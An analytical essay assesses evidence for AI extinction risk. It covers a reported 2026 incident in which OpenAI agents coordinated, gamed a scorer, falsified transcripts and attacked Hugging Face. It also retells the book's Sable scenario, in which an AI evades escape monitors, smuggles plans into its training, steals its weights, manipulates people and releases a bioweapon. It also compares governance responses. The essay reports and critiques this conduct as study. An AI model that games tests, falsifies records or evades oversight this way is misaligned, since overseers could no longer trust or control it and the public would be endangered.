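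*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, predicts the path of AI progress from 2025 through 2027 and contains many figures that anyone can check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by two members of the project (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. By July 2026, with more data, a preliminary analysis put the pace at about 75%. At the 65% pace, the scenario's leap from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027, and Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further. The grades mostly measure speed, so they help estimate when superintelligence might arrive but hardly help predict whether anyone will have solved alignment by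 then.

### What a test needs

An observation tests a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, or the reverse. It is not enough that the observation fits the claim, since it may fit the opposite claim equally well. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(observation, given that the claim is true) / P(observation, given that the claim is false).

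People can agree on how strongly an observation supports the claim and still disagree about how likely the claim is. Suppose an observation is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so that it doubles the odds each person gives the claim. Someone who started at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, would move to odds of 2 to 1, or about 67%. Someone who started at 10% would move to about 18%, and someone who started at 90% would move to about 95%.

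Kraus begins his review with a post from 1 April 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which Yudkowsky called it obvious that humanity would not solve alignment. Anyone who sincerely found this obvious in 2022 was already nearly certain, so only evidence against the claim could have changed their confidence much afterwards.

No one, including Yudkowsky and Soares, can count misbehaviour as strong support for the claim and good behaviour as no evidence at all. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a certain kind of misbehaviour has an 80% chance of appearing by now if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false. If the claim starts at a probability of 50%, seeing the misbehaviour raises it to 67%. Not seeing it lowers the probability to 25%, because its absence had a 20% chance if the claim is true and a 60% chance if it is false.

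If misbehaviour was unlikely whether or not the pessimists are right, they can count it as evidence for their view without counting its absence as much evidence against it. Suppose the chance of seeing it was 2% if they are right and 1% if they are wrong. Seeing it would raise the probability of their view from 50% to 67%, but not seeing it would lower that probability only to about 49.7%. The lack of attempted takeovers is similarly weak evidence if S.K. is right that current systems could not succeed. Training directly rewards ordinary friendliness, so both sides should expect plenty of it now, but anyone who thought it would be hard to produce even at today's level of ability should have become less pessimistic.

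### The attack on Hugging Face

The most striking evidence since the book appeared comes from July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI (systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models.

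*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the attack to a set of cybersecurity tests, some of which were unintentionally impossible to solve. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many worked together on ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

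Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the others. They also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had reached an answer, but as far as the investigators understand, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so much of this effort was unnecessary.

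The incident supports the view that training leaves systems with goals their makers did not intend. OpenAI wanted the agents to solve security problems within set limits, but they broke those limits trying to get a passing score. The incident resembles the CoinRun experiment, except that these agents understood the limits and tried to hide their actions.

The incident only partly separates the two theories. In November 2025, Barnett and colleagues named reward hacking, in which a system earns its score without doing the task, among the most plausible future risks from AI, so both theories predicted cheating on a test. Coordination among hundreds of agents and an attack on an outside company fit Yudkowsky and Soares's theory better than they fit the view that faults will be rare and ordinary. But people also cheat in groups, and wanting to pass a test is very different from wanting a world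 without humans.

The incident is strong evidence against the view that companies had already solved alignment by 2026. It is weaker evidence that alignment will not be solved in time, because most optimists thought only that somebody would solve it later, and they also expected the systems of 2026 to have serious faults.

### Other evidence from 2025 and 2026

The July attack was one of many incidents. In May 2026 METR published a *Frontier Risk Report*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models. The report documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents broke out of test environments, some made up results, and some tried to hide what they had done.

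The count of 44 incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how often agents behaved properly and whether observers had become better at catching misbehavior. Barnett and colleagues argue that OpenAI's models became dramatically more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, noticed problems and patched them. That is compatible with the 44 incidents. Models may answer typical requests more obediently each year while their worst failures become more serious, simply because a weak model could not have broken into another company, however badly its training had gone. The worst failures matter more to the risk of extinction than the typical answer does.

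Good results in safety tests are also weaker evidence of alignment if a system can tell that it is being tested. S.K. thinks that the best current models probably can. In another invented example, an aligned model passes a test 99% of the time, while a misaligned model passes 20% of the time if it does not recognise the test and 95% of the time if it does. In the first case, a pass is about five times as likely from the aligned model. In the second, it is only about 1.04 times as likely, so a pass is almost no evidence of alignment. The July agents were openly concerned with how a grader would read their transcripts, so this is no longer only a theoretical worry.

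One hopeful sign is that AI did much of the work of investigating AI. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, because people could not have read over a thousand very long transcripts in the time available. They found such agents often unreliable, but could not have done the investigation without them. They noticed no case of the model lying in its analysis, though they were not confident they would have caught one. Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage from it, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), but he thinks this will probably change with later models.

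This mildly supports Christiano's expectation that AI will help with alignment before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. But sorting transcripts is much easier than finding a new alignment method, and the investigators' caution shows how quickly an AI's help becomes less useful once people stop trusting the AI.

### How the authors and others read the year

In September 2026, a year after their book came out, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* with Duncan Sabien. It recounts the year's events and considers how the book has aged. The title suggests that they think events have moved toward the outcome the book predicts. Their recap begins with the spread of agents that can automate hours of programming, followed by Anthropic's Mythos, a model that they credit with hacking ability at the level of a nation state. It then covers the agents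 that started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were attacking other companies by July, and a similar incident at Anthropic in which AI agents manipulated people.

The recap combines evidence about how soon superintelligence may arrive with evidence about whether training works. Better agents and a model that can hack like a state suggest that superintelligence may arrive sooner, which makes the time-bound claim more likely even if training works as well as optimists hope. Only the escapes and attacks bear on whether training works. The authors also chose the events after they had happened, which is natural in an anniversary essay but is a weaker test than Lifland and Kokotajlo's check of predictions they had already published.

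*One Year Closer* adopts a description by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in which several secret AI "civilizations" rose and collapsed at OpenAI over the summer, and agents gathered resources and systematically studied their own mortality. This behavior would distinguish the theories better than cheating does, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect almost any goal to give a system reasons to acquire resources and preserve itself, while a theory of ordinary software faults gives no particular reason to expect either. METR's investigators cannot settle how accurate the description is for the whole summer, since they concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July and the earlier incidents in training were outside their scope.

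Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, made the strongest claim for the theory. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), he called the incident "exactly what has been predicted" and thought readers would have dismissed it as too obvious if it had been posted as fiction. He also wrote that it matched the predictions on more levels at once than he had been considering, so he apparently had not foreseen all of it. *AGI Ruin* warned in 2022 that systems would satisfy their training without sharing its purpose, and would at some point deceive their makers. It did not specify how capable systems would be when the deception started, so the prediction would also have counted as right if the deception had started in 2024 or 2030.

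Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, titled her personal interpretation of the attack *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last one. Mother Jones quotes her as saying that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure describes how serious the incident felt to her, not the probability of a takeover. Her surprise is still informative, because someone who takes an unexpected event seriously is treating it as evidence, which is harder to say of someone who finds that every event fits their view.

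The critics' complaints from 2025 still apply to much of this. Collier thought the book did not fully explain its premises, and a year of incidents does not explain them either. Soares now sometimes states a milder conclusion than the book's title. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, written for the news site Zeteo in September 2026, he calls everyone's death "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques. He adds that a weaker view, that the chance of extinction is at least 10%, has become mainstream among AI researchers. The year's evidence is consistent with both views, because a person who thinks the risk is 10% and one who thinks it is 95% would both have expected increasingly capable agents to misbehave dangerously.

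### What weaker systems can settle

Evidence from systems below superhuman level has already established that present training can leave capable AI systems with goals their makers did not intend, and that some of these systems will deceive people to pursue those goals. Researchers can also test whether repairs last, which is closer to the main point of disagreement.

After the attack, METR asked companies to let independent experts investigate the root causes of serious incidents. As The Decoder describes the proposal, the experts would ask what motives drove the agents, how training produced those motives, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. If engineers trace the July behaviour to a particular part of training and remove it, the next, more capable models will provide a test. Good behaviour in situations that nobody trained them on would make the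 time-bound claim less likely, while a return of the same behaviour in a form that is harder to detect would make it more likely. Both sides could record their predictions before the next model is ready, and we would learn more from checking them than from another year of arguing over incidents afterwards.

Barnett and colleagues have in effect made such a prediction. They expect a long period in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and people notice problems and correct them. The summer of 2026 looks like an early part of that period, and the results are mixed. OpenAI slowed some of its research and strengthened its security and monitoring, which is the correction Barnett and colleagues predicted. But on Yudkowsky and Soares's account, the escapes began in May, and OpenAI only partly disclosed them at the end of July.

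Tests on weaker systems cannot show how an AI will behave once it could defeat everyone. Until rebellion could succeed, a model that shares our goals looks the same as one that behaves well only because rebellion would fail. Tools that read a system's goals directly would get around this problem, but Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether such tools will be good enough. Until they are, a long record of alignment fixes that last should lower anyone's estimate of the danger, though someone who expects behaviour to change sharply once an AI could defeat everyone can reasonably lower it by less.

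Bets could help test the claim. In a discussion of the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines or what they supposedly imply. Someone who predicts extinction could never collect on a bet that it will happen, so the two sides would have to find earlier events on which they disagree.

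## The story of Sable, step by step

Part II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes how an AI, Sable, could escape from the company that made it, gain power for about three years and then end human life. In a coda, Yudkowsky and Soares call the details speculative and say they predict only the ending, if the world keeps racing to develop AI.

The plot still shows what has to be true besides misalignment before an AI can kill everyone. Misalignment means only that Sable's goals differ from the ones its makers intended. The story also makes assumptions about what Sable can do, what people notice and how they respond, and how fast anyone can build things.

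### Realization

According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, the company Galvanic has just finished training Sable. Sable has a humanlike long-term memory and reasons in long lists of numbers instead of words. It also thinks better the more machines it runs on, which Galvanic's scientists call a "parallel scaling law". To test Sable, Galvanic runs it for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) and gives it hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven conjecture related to prime numbers.

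Sable spends part of the night on the mathematics and the rest on learning and improving how it thinks. After an hour its reasoning has changed so much that Galvanic's alarms, which rely on older patterns of thought, no longer reliably detect plans to escape. Sable concludes that it could accomplish more without its constraints. It has no direct internet access, but Galvanic will train it further the next day on whatever thinking seems to have produced good answers, so Sable works its plan into its mathematics. It proves some modest theorems and leaves the Riemann hypothesis alone to avoid attention. The engineers are pleased with the results and, by training on them, unknowingly pass the plan on to later copies. Days later Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers.

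Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, a page of the book's online supplement, that Sable's goals come from the book's general argument for misalignment. If that argument is right, it explains why Sable wants to escape and hides that desire.

To succeed, Sable also has to understand its own training well enough to steer it and be far more capable than Galvanic believes. Galvanic has to miss both facts and release it within days. The plot adds these conditions. According to the supplement's questions about the story, Galvanic is written as fairly careful so that Sable faces a challenge, and as insufficiently careful partly because that is realistic. The physical world hardly matters yet because Galvanic supplies the chips and electricity.

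### Expansion

Copies of Sable on customers' networks begin to coordinate. They steal Sable's weights and get hold of 2,000 GPUs, one per cent of the number used in the overnight test. An unmonitored copy running on these GPUs directs the others. Sable wants to make itself smarter but faces its own alignment problem, because further training might change its goals. Instead, it breaks into Galvanic and replaces Sable-mini, a smaller model intended for the public, with a version it designed.

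For two months Sable-mini quietly collects money and human helpers. It befriends lonely people, takes remote jobs under false identities and promotes robotics research. Three months later, Sable's main concern is competition. It begins to sabotage rival AI companies but can't reach some military laboratories whose networks have no outside connection. It therefore looks for a way to weaken human control while keeping the infrastructure it still depends on.

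Sable designs a contagious virus with the help of a specialist model, and the virus spreads from an institute in San Francisco. Infected people get something like a mild cold and develop several cancers about a month later. The world turns every GPU over to Sable-mini, which works out individual treatments. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity has died, and the shortage of workers has ended all resistance to automation. A year later, the cancers come back, and factories start making humanoid robots to replace the dead.

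If almost any goal makes resources and safety useful, misalignment explains why Sable wants resources and is hostile to rivals. It doesn't explain why Sable's copies stay loyal, since copies that do different work for months might come to want different things, and one of them could expose the rest. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which makes cooperation among Sable's copies easier to believe, but the investigators concentrated on a single week.

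This part of the story depends more on people missing the signs than the first chapter does. For more than five months, nobody at Galvanic, its customers, the banks or any intelligence agency connects the thefts, the false identities and the sabotage. After the outbreak, police arrest a researcher who says that his AI suggested the work, but the logs show his model repeatedly warning him against it, so the one good lead yields nothing. The story also assumes that Sable is excellent at hacking, persuasion and biology at once, and that industry can produce capable robots in large numbers within a couple of years.

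The specialist model fits awkwardly with the book's thesis because it is both very capable in its field and obedient. It is smarter than Sable in biomedicine, and it follows orders because Sable has "lobotomized" it. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that Sable is a better engineer than any person, or that narrow systems are easier to control. The second answer would raise the question of why Galvanic did not build narrow systems too.

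### Ascension

Three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory, Sable understands its own workings completely. It can now rewrite itself without changing what it wants, and it does so again and again until it is a superintelligence. In about a week it develops molecular factories that build copies of themselves from common elements in the air, perhaps doubling in number every hour. It builds fusion reactors across the planet and lets the oceans boil to carry off their heat. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would probably kill the remaining people deliberately. If it didn't, they would die from the heat or the loss of crops or sunlight. Sable then turns the Earth and the other solid planets into machinery and sends probes to other stars.

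This ending requires Sable to have a goal that is always better served by more matter and energy and that gives no weight to people. An AI with mistaken but limited goals might have stopped once it had a secure supply of computers. The chapter also assumes that self-improvement leads quickly to superintelligence and that molecular machines of this kind are possible. Whether people detect Sable no longer matters, because they depend on it for medicine and much of their labour.

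In this story, Sable solves alignment, and it takes three years. Christiano and other optimists hope that AI systems will do alignment research for humanity, but Sable, the only AI in the story that can do it, is working against us.

### Without the sudden jump

Scott Alexander, who worked with the *AI 2027* team, dislikes the parallel scaling law most. In his review on Astral Codex Ten, he calls it a "deus ex machina" because it turns a world in which many AIs gradually improve into one in which a single AI suddenly becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares differ from more moderate pessimists on exactly this point. He argues that they should have spent more time defending such a technique if they think it is likely, and that otherwise he can't see what it is for except to rig the scenario in their favour.

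One commenter's list, *Why do I think the story involves a lot of discontinuity*, sets out what Galvanic would have had to overlook. A company would normally find and use a poor version of parallel scaling first, so the good version would be less of a surprise. Galvanic apparently never studies the technique on a smaller scale and runs no serious tests before release. An AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis overnight should also have had slightly weaker predecessors, which would already have changed the world and might have helped with safety research. The proof would also have been cheap. The whole run takes 3.2 million GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $6 million to $13 million at the commenter's price of $2 to $4 an hour, although the commenter puts the total at about $3 million.

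The commenter places the story among the most abrupt 15% of courses that AI progress might take, and *AI 2027* among the most abrupt 35%. These rankings are for abruptness, not overall speed. Sable leaps ahead in one night but then makes little progress on its own intelligence for three years.

The story could end the same way without the leap. In *AI 2027*, as Alexander describes it, an AI becomes misaligned little by little during internal testing, and people gradually hand it the economy because that makes economic sense. But a gradual course makes the ending less certain, because people have more chances to catch the problem. The commenter thinks it might only complicate matters in many cases, but would substantially reduce the risk overall.

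A rapid leap plays a major role in the Sable chapters, but as Collier points out, the idea gets two sentences in the book's introduction and no defence. After reading an earlier version of her review, Yudkowsky told her that he doesn't believe his arguments depend on a leap. She also recalls his old prediction that AIs would spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, whereas they have spent plenty of time there. Yudkowsky is right that extinction does not require a leap, but a smoother story such as *AI 2027* does not justify the certainty that Collier objects to.

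A film version of the story removes most of the leap. AI in Context, the YouTube channel of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made a 40-minute film of the story and the book's main arguments. Messinger and Floyd (2026) announced it in *New Video* on 10 March. AI in Context lists the changes in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the film. The film's Sable reasons in text, as current language models do. It runs as many separate copies instead of one mind spread over 200,000 GPUs, and it retrains itself directly instead of subtly influencing what Galvanic does the next day. The film also leaves out the long-term memory, the specialist model and the proof that Sable withheld.

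They did this because a short film needed a simpler plot and because they wanted a Sable closer to existing systems, to show that more capable versions of today's technology might be dangerous enough. They add that they are not calling the book's choices unrealistic. The film also includes critics. Its interviewees, among them a sitting US congressman and a former AI adviser to Donald Trump, reacted to the book in very different ways, according to 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026).

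The new version addresses part of Alexander's complaint, but it requires Galvanic to be more careless. Text is easier to monitor than lists of numbers, even if an AI is not always honest in its written reasoning. A system changing its own weights is also far more conspicuous than one having useful thoughts during a mathematics test.

### With an earlier warning

If the alarm had worked on the first night, Galvanic could have stopped the run, and Sable would not have escaped. Humanity would then face the next model, at Galvanic or elsewhere, and the outcome would depend on how companies and governments had responded to the warning. Alexander believes that Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to waste it. They may be right, but that is a claim about institutions, and someone could reject it while accepting everything the book says about misaligned goals. Yudkowsky and Soares are not dogmatic about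 this. Their list of questions includes whether the world would be better prepared if the story started later, and they answer, "We can hope so."

A warning in the fourth month would be less useful, because by then Sable has stolen its weights and has copies everywhere. It still needs power stations, chip factories and repair crews that people run, so governments could fight it by shutting down data centres, though this would do enormous damage. After the virus outbreak, a warning would be almost useless, because governments could hardly switch off Sable-mini without cutting off millions of patients from treatment.

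Rival AIs could also provide a warning. The commenter complains that only Sable does anything meaningful, although other systems of similar ability should exist, especially during the long period when Sable hardly improves. Yudkowsky and Soares say they wrote about a single AI partly because that is realistic. If every advanced system is misaligned, a rival would not protect people out of goodwill, though it might expose Sable to protect itself. One strong, aligned rival would make the ending much less likely, but its absence comes from the premise that alignment has failed everywhere, not from anything in the plot.

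### With slower construction

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, disputes the part of these stories that happens outside computers. *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026) accepts that a machine could be better than the best of us at nearly everything, but criticises *AI 2027*, in which a superintelligence, Consensus-1, kills humanity in 2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. Kaveh thinks such scenarios treat the physical world like a computer that someone can hack. He argues that moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that nobody could prepare a coordinated worldwide attack without being noticed.

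The Sable story has a partial answer. Sable hides its early preparations, but the largest ones take place in public. People welcome the construction because they are dying and short of workers, and they build the robots and hand over the computing power themselves. Kaveh's point about time still applies, since there must be enough capable robots to keep mines, power grids and chip factories running as the workforce shrinks.

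His objection is strongest against the last chapter. Starting from a single gram, machines that doubled every hour would outweigh the atmosphere in just over three days, so the chapter's plausibility depends on whether such machines can exist and what slows them down. In the story, waste heat is the limit. Collier finds some elements of the scenario plausible but singles out its tiny machines "with the strength of diamond" as a Yudkowsky classic. The 80,000 Hours page that accompanies the film lists sources on how realistic the story is. They cover scheming, resistance to shutdown, biological risk and large gains from a single run, but not robot factories or molecular machines.

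Sable could do without the molecular machines. With enough ordinary robots, it would no longer need people, and extinction would take years instead of weeks. If useful robots also took decades to develop, Sable would have to keep a large human workforce alive and risk discovery all that time. Humanity might still lose control to Sable, but extinction would not come nearly as soon as it does in the book.

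### This route or any route

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they never needed this particular plot. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* they say they chose an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario" from the plausible ones. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have gone straight from the overnight test to the superintelligence of the final chapter. Yudkowsky and Soares thought readers would find that less plausible, and they also wanted to show how many options an escaped AI would have.

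The authors added the middle of the story to make it more believable, but Alexander's doubts are largely about that part. He complains that each twist, from the stolen cryptocurrency to the bioweapon, gives readers another chance to say the story sounds crazy. He suspects that Sable gains power through dramatic events because the authors are still answering critics from 2005, who insisted that nobody would hand power to a misaligned AI.

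*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defends sudden change by citing the news of the atomic bomb in August 1945 and the arrival of ChatGPT in 2022. Both surprised the public. But the bomb's makers had worked on it for years and had tested it three weeks earlier, while Galvanic has no idea what it has built, so public surprise is poor evidence for the kind of jump in the story.

The coda repeats a chess comparison that Soares makes elsewhere, but with the program Stockfish as the opponent instead of Magnus Carlsen. Kaveh rejects such comparisons because a chessboard has none of the friction of the physical world. Chess players also start with equal pieces, whereas people in the story start with nearly all the factories, power stations and armies. An AI with a large enough advantage in intelligence might overcome that, but we can't tell from the comparison how large the advantage has to be.

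The number of possible routes matters only if they can fail separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an escaped AI has ten independent ways to take over and each has a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

Suppose every route also requires the AI to avoid being stopped until it can do without human workers, and that it has a 30% chance of doing so. The total falls to 0.3 × 0.89, or about 27%, and adding more routes can never raise it above 30%. An objection to this shared step, such as Kaveh's, therefore lowers the chance of the ending however many routes there are, while an objection to a single route, such as the bioweapon or the stolen cryptocurrency, barely changes it.

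Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues for examining the actual pathways to catastrophe, because this usually reveals more familiar risks and less sweeping remedies than those who predict disaster propose. It claims no expertise in AI and doubts that AI systems act on motives of their own, so it rejects much more than the story's plot. Its advice is still useful to someone who accepts that Sable has such motives. Better protection of model weights, checks on who rents large amounts of computing power and tighter security at biological laboratories would each obstruct Sable at a particular point. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a superintelligence to find a way around all of them, but Sable is not yet a superintelligence during the three years when it would have to do so.

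## Scenario sets in which only a halt changes the outcome

The Sable story follows one course of events, so readers can't learn from it whether a different policy would have saved anyone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares policies by describing four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. Peter Barnett (not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize) and Aaron Scher of MIRI's Technical Governance Team wrote this research agenda, which contains about 400 questions. They say it gives the team's views rather than those of MIRI as a whole. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version with text from April 2026, calls a global halt the only sufficient response.

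### Four responses to advanced AI

In Off Switch and Halt, governments first build the laws, institutions and technical means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. If they later use this off switch, the halt could last years, decades or even centuries. An emergency, such as an AI copying itself out of its developer's control, might start it. Narrow AI for biology and medicine could continue, and a closely watched international project might work slowly on more advanced systems. The halt would end once humanity had good reason to believe that further development would not cause a catastrophe.

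In the US National Project, the American government takes increasing control of AI development at home, keeps chips and secrets from other countries, and races to superintelligence, probably by having AI systems do the research. Its goal is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody can challenge it. Barnett and Scher compare this with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program, each of which cost about half a percent of US GDP in its most expensive years. They consider the plan reckless but discuss it because influential people propose it and the government may well try it.

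The Light-Touch scenario is close to the present situation. Companies decide what to build, and the government helps with security and perhaps discourages the most dangerous competition. Barnett and Scher doubt that this can last, because they can't imagine governments staying out once AI affects military power.

In Threat of Sabotage, rival countries keep each other's AI weak by threatening to wreck any project that goes too far. This resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an idea that *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases on nuclear deterrence. They argue that a state has reason to stop a rival's bid for superintelligence because the rival would either lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and could then dominate everyone else.

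The state would begin with espionage, then secretly tamper with training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack data centres or their power plants with cyberweapons, and finally with missiles. The rival could try to bury its data centre, but construction would take three to five times as long as usual and could itself be sabotaged. Each side therefore expects to lose any project that alarms the other, and holds back. Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers are already in this position.

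Barnett and Scher are less sure that the standoff would be stable. Each country has to be able to see what its rivals are doing and disrupt it before they finish. Security at AI companies must be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough for foreign governments to spy on the companies. Countries might also run out of sabotage methods as their rivals learn to block them.

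These four futures can turn into one another. Barnett and Scher hope, for instance, that the leaders of a National Project would notice the danger and switch to a halt.

### How the risk ratings follow restraint

Barnett and Scher rate each future on the risk of loss of control, misuse (people using AI to cause a catastrophe, for example with biological weapons), war between great powers, and bad lock-in (such as a lasting worldwide dictatorship). The ratings are their own judgements and don't include probabilities.

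| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The more a response restrains the most advanced AI work, the lower its loss-of-control rating. A halt stops that work and is rated Low, while sabotage slows it and is rated Mid. The National Project and Light-Touch let it continue and are rated High.

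In the National Project scenario, a government holds back AI development in other countries but continues its own. Barnett and Scher consider the project's centralised ability to impose safeguards an advantage, but they give it the same loss-of-control rating as many competing companies. Their scale has only three levels, so the shared rating can hide real differences, and they suggest ways to make such a project marginally safer. But they think the precautions a racing government is likely to take would not lower the risk to Mid.

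The table has no row for pacing, but Barnett and Scher discuss something similar as one possible ending of Light-Touch. In that ending, the United States and China watch each other's projects and gradually allow more capable systems. They object that no agreement can currently ban misaligned AI while allowing AI to become more capable, because nobody can reliably tell an aligned system from a misaligned one.

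That is a strong objection to signing such an agreement today, but a weaker one to a slow programme that spends its first years learning to tell the two apart and stops if it can't. The risk of pacing also depends more on how hard alignment is than the risk of any other response does, so a table that omits pacing makes alignment research look less important than it may be.

### The assumption behind the ratings

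In an appendix, Barnett and Scher list the assumptions that readers are most likely to dispute, and say their predictions and plans would change if these were substantially wrong. The list includes the assumptions that governments can agree on and enforce a halt, and that AI will go from roughly human level to superhuman in less than a decade. They also assume that alignment is a hard technical problem and that misaligned advanced AI poses a substantial risk of loss of control.

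Another item on the list, "No one wins a race to ASI" (artificial superintelligence), follows from the assumption about alignment. If any superintelligence built soon would probably be misaligned and cause extinction whoever built it, a Chinese victory is about as bad as an American one, and the United States loses its main reason to race. MIRI predicts that even if America won, the AI systems themselves would eventually hold the power. If alignment worked, the winner would have an obedient superintelligence, so it would matter enormously who won.

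Barnett and Scher are less certain about alignment than the table might suggest. They write that it is "unclear exactly how hard" alignment is and that the necessary research may take decades. They also think avoiding the risks of a race to superintelligence is probably possible in principle. This is the time-bound claim, stated more cautiously than in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

A High rating is compatible with this uncertainty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a racing project has a 90% chance of losing control if alignment is hard and a 10% chance if it is manageable. Someone who thinks the two are equally likely gets an overall risk of

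0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5,

or 50%, which anybody would call high. Someone who gives only a 10% chance that alignment is hard gets 18%. That is still alarming, but much of it comes from the chance that people fail at something they could have done, and more care would reduce that part.

Barnett and Scher's research questions include how a National Project could find out whether alignment is hard. They suggest looking at jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get a model to break its rules, because developers who can't prevent those will probably struggle with subtler problems. They also give special importance to finding a plan that would let a project either build aligned AI or safely notice that it was failing. The agenda therefore allows for alignment to succeed, but the table has no separate ratings for that outcome.

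Barnett and Scher also list "Not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt. A halt gives researchers more time, but Barnett and Scher leave most questions about how development would resume for later. The Low rating for loss of control therefore holds only while the halt lasts. Once it ends, someone may build a superintelligence, and the outcome will depend on whether the research done in the meantime worked. MIRI describes a halt as sufficient without adding that this is true only if the halt never ends or if researchers use it to solve alignment.

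### The same table if alignment is manageable

The table below re-rates the four futures, assuming instead that alignment is manageable, meaning that the methods available when superintelligence arrives will work for a developer who takes reasonable care. The new ratings are this report's own, and Barnett and Scher have not endorsed them.

| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
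|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High → Mid | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High → Mid | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid → Low | Low | High | Mid |

The National Project stays above Low because it is still a race. Among the ways it could fail, Barnett and Scher list a case in which alignment is easy but the project rushes and gets it wrong. Under Light-Touch, many companies would be building powerful systems, and a single careless one might cause a disaster. Threat of Sabotage drops to Low because slower progress leaves more time for care. If alignment were so easy that even a rushed developer got it right, the whole column would be Low.

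The misuse ratings stay the same, since a terrorist with a copy of a powerful model would want one that follows instructions. War is at least as likely. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to attack a rival's project even if the rival can control its AI, and a government that expects to control its superintelligence has more reason to race.

The risk of lock-in may even rise, because a would-be dictator needs a superintelligence that obeys him. A misaligned one would disempower him along with everyone else. The table can't show this increase because the National Project already has the highest rating for lock-in.

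Even after these changes, a halt is at least as good as every alternative in every column. It now ties with at least one alternative for the lowest risk of loss of control, but it still has the lowest risk of war. The ranking in the table therefore does not depend on the assumption that alignment is hard.

Barnett and Scher mention that a halt would delay the benefits of AI and be difficult to implement, but the table rates neither drawback. The assumption about alignment matters mainly because it makes these drawbacks look small. A delay of several decades matters little if a race would probably kill everyone. But if alignment is manageable, the delay could lead to many deaths that better medicine would have prevented, and a careful, slower programme might avoid most of the danger without it.

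The ratings also assume that each response works roughly as described. A halt that several countries secretly ignored would not deserve a Low rating for loss of control, and one that a superpower imposed by force might not deserve a Low rating for war. Lock-in is harder to judge. Barnett and Scher rate its risk Mid for a halt, the same as for Light-Touch and Threat of Sabotage, but write elsewhere that an off switch run jointly carries relatively little risk of authoritarian control. They acknowledge that central control over computing power could help a dictator, and want several countries to share that control.

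### Pessimists who reject a halt

Hendrycks and colleagues compare almost the same options and reach a different conclusion. They reject a hands-off policy, a voluntary moratorium and a national bid for monopoly. They favor a strategy in which states deter one another through sabotage, keep AI from terrorists and strengthen their own economies. They object that armies want the capabilities that would trigger a moratorium, such as hacking, and that without a way to check on one another, each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own.

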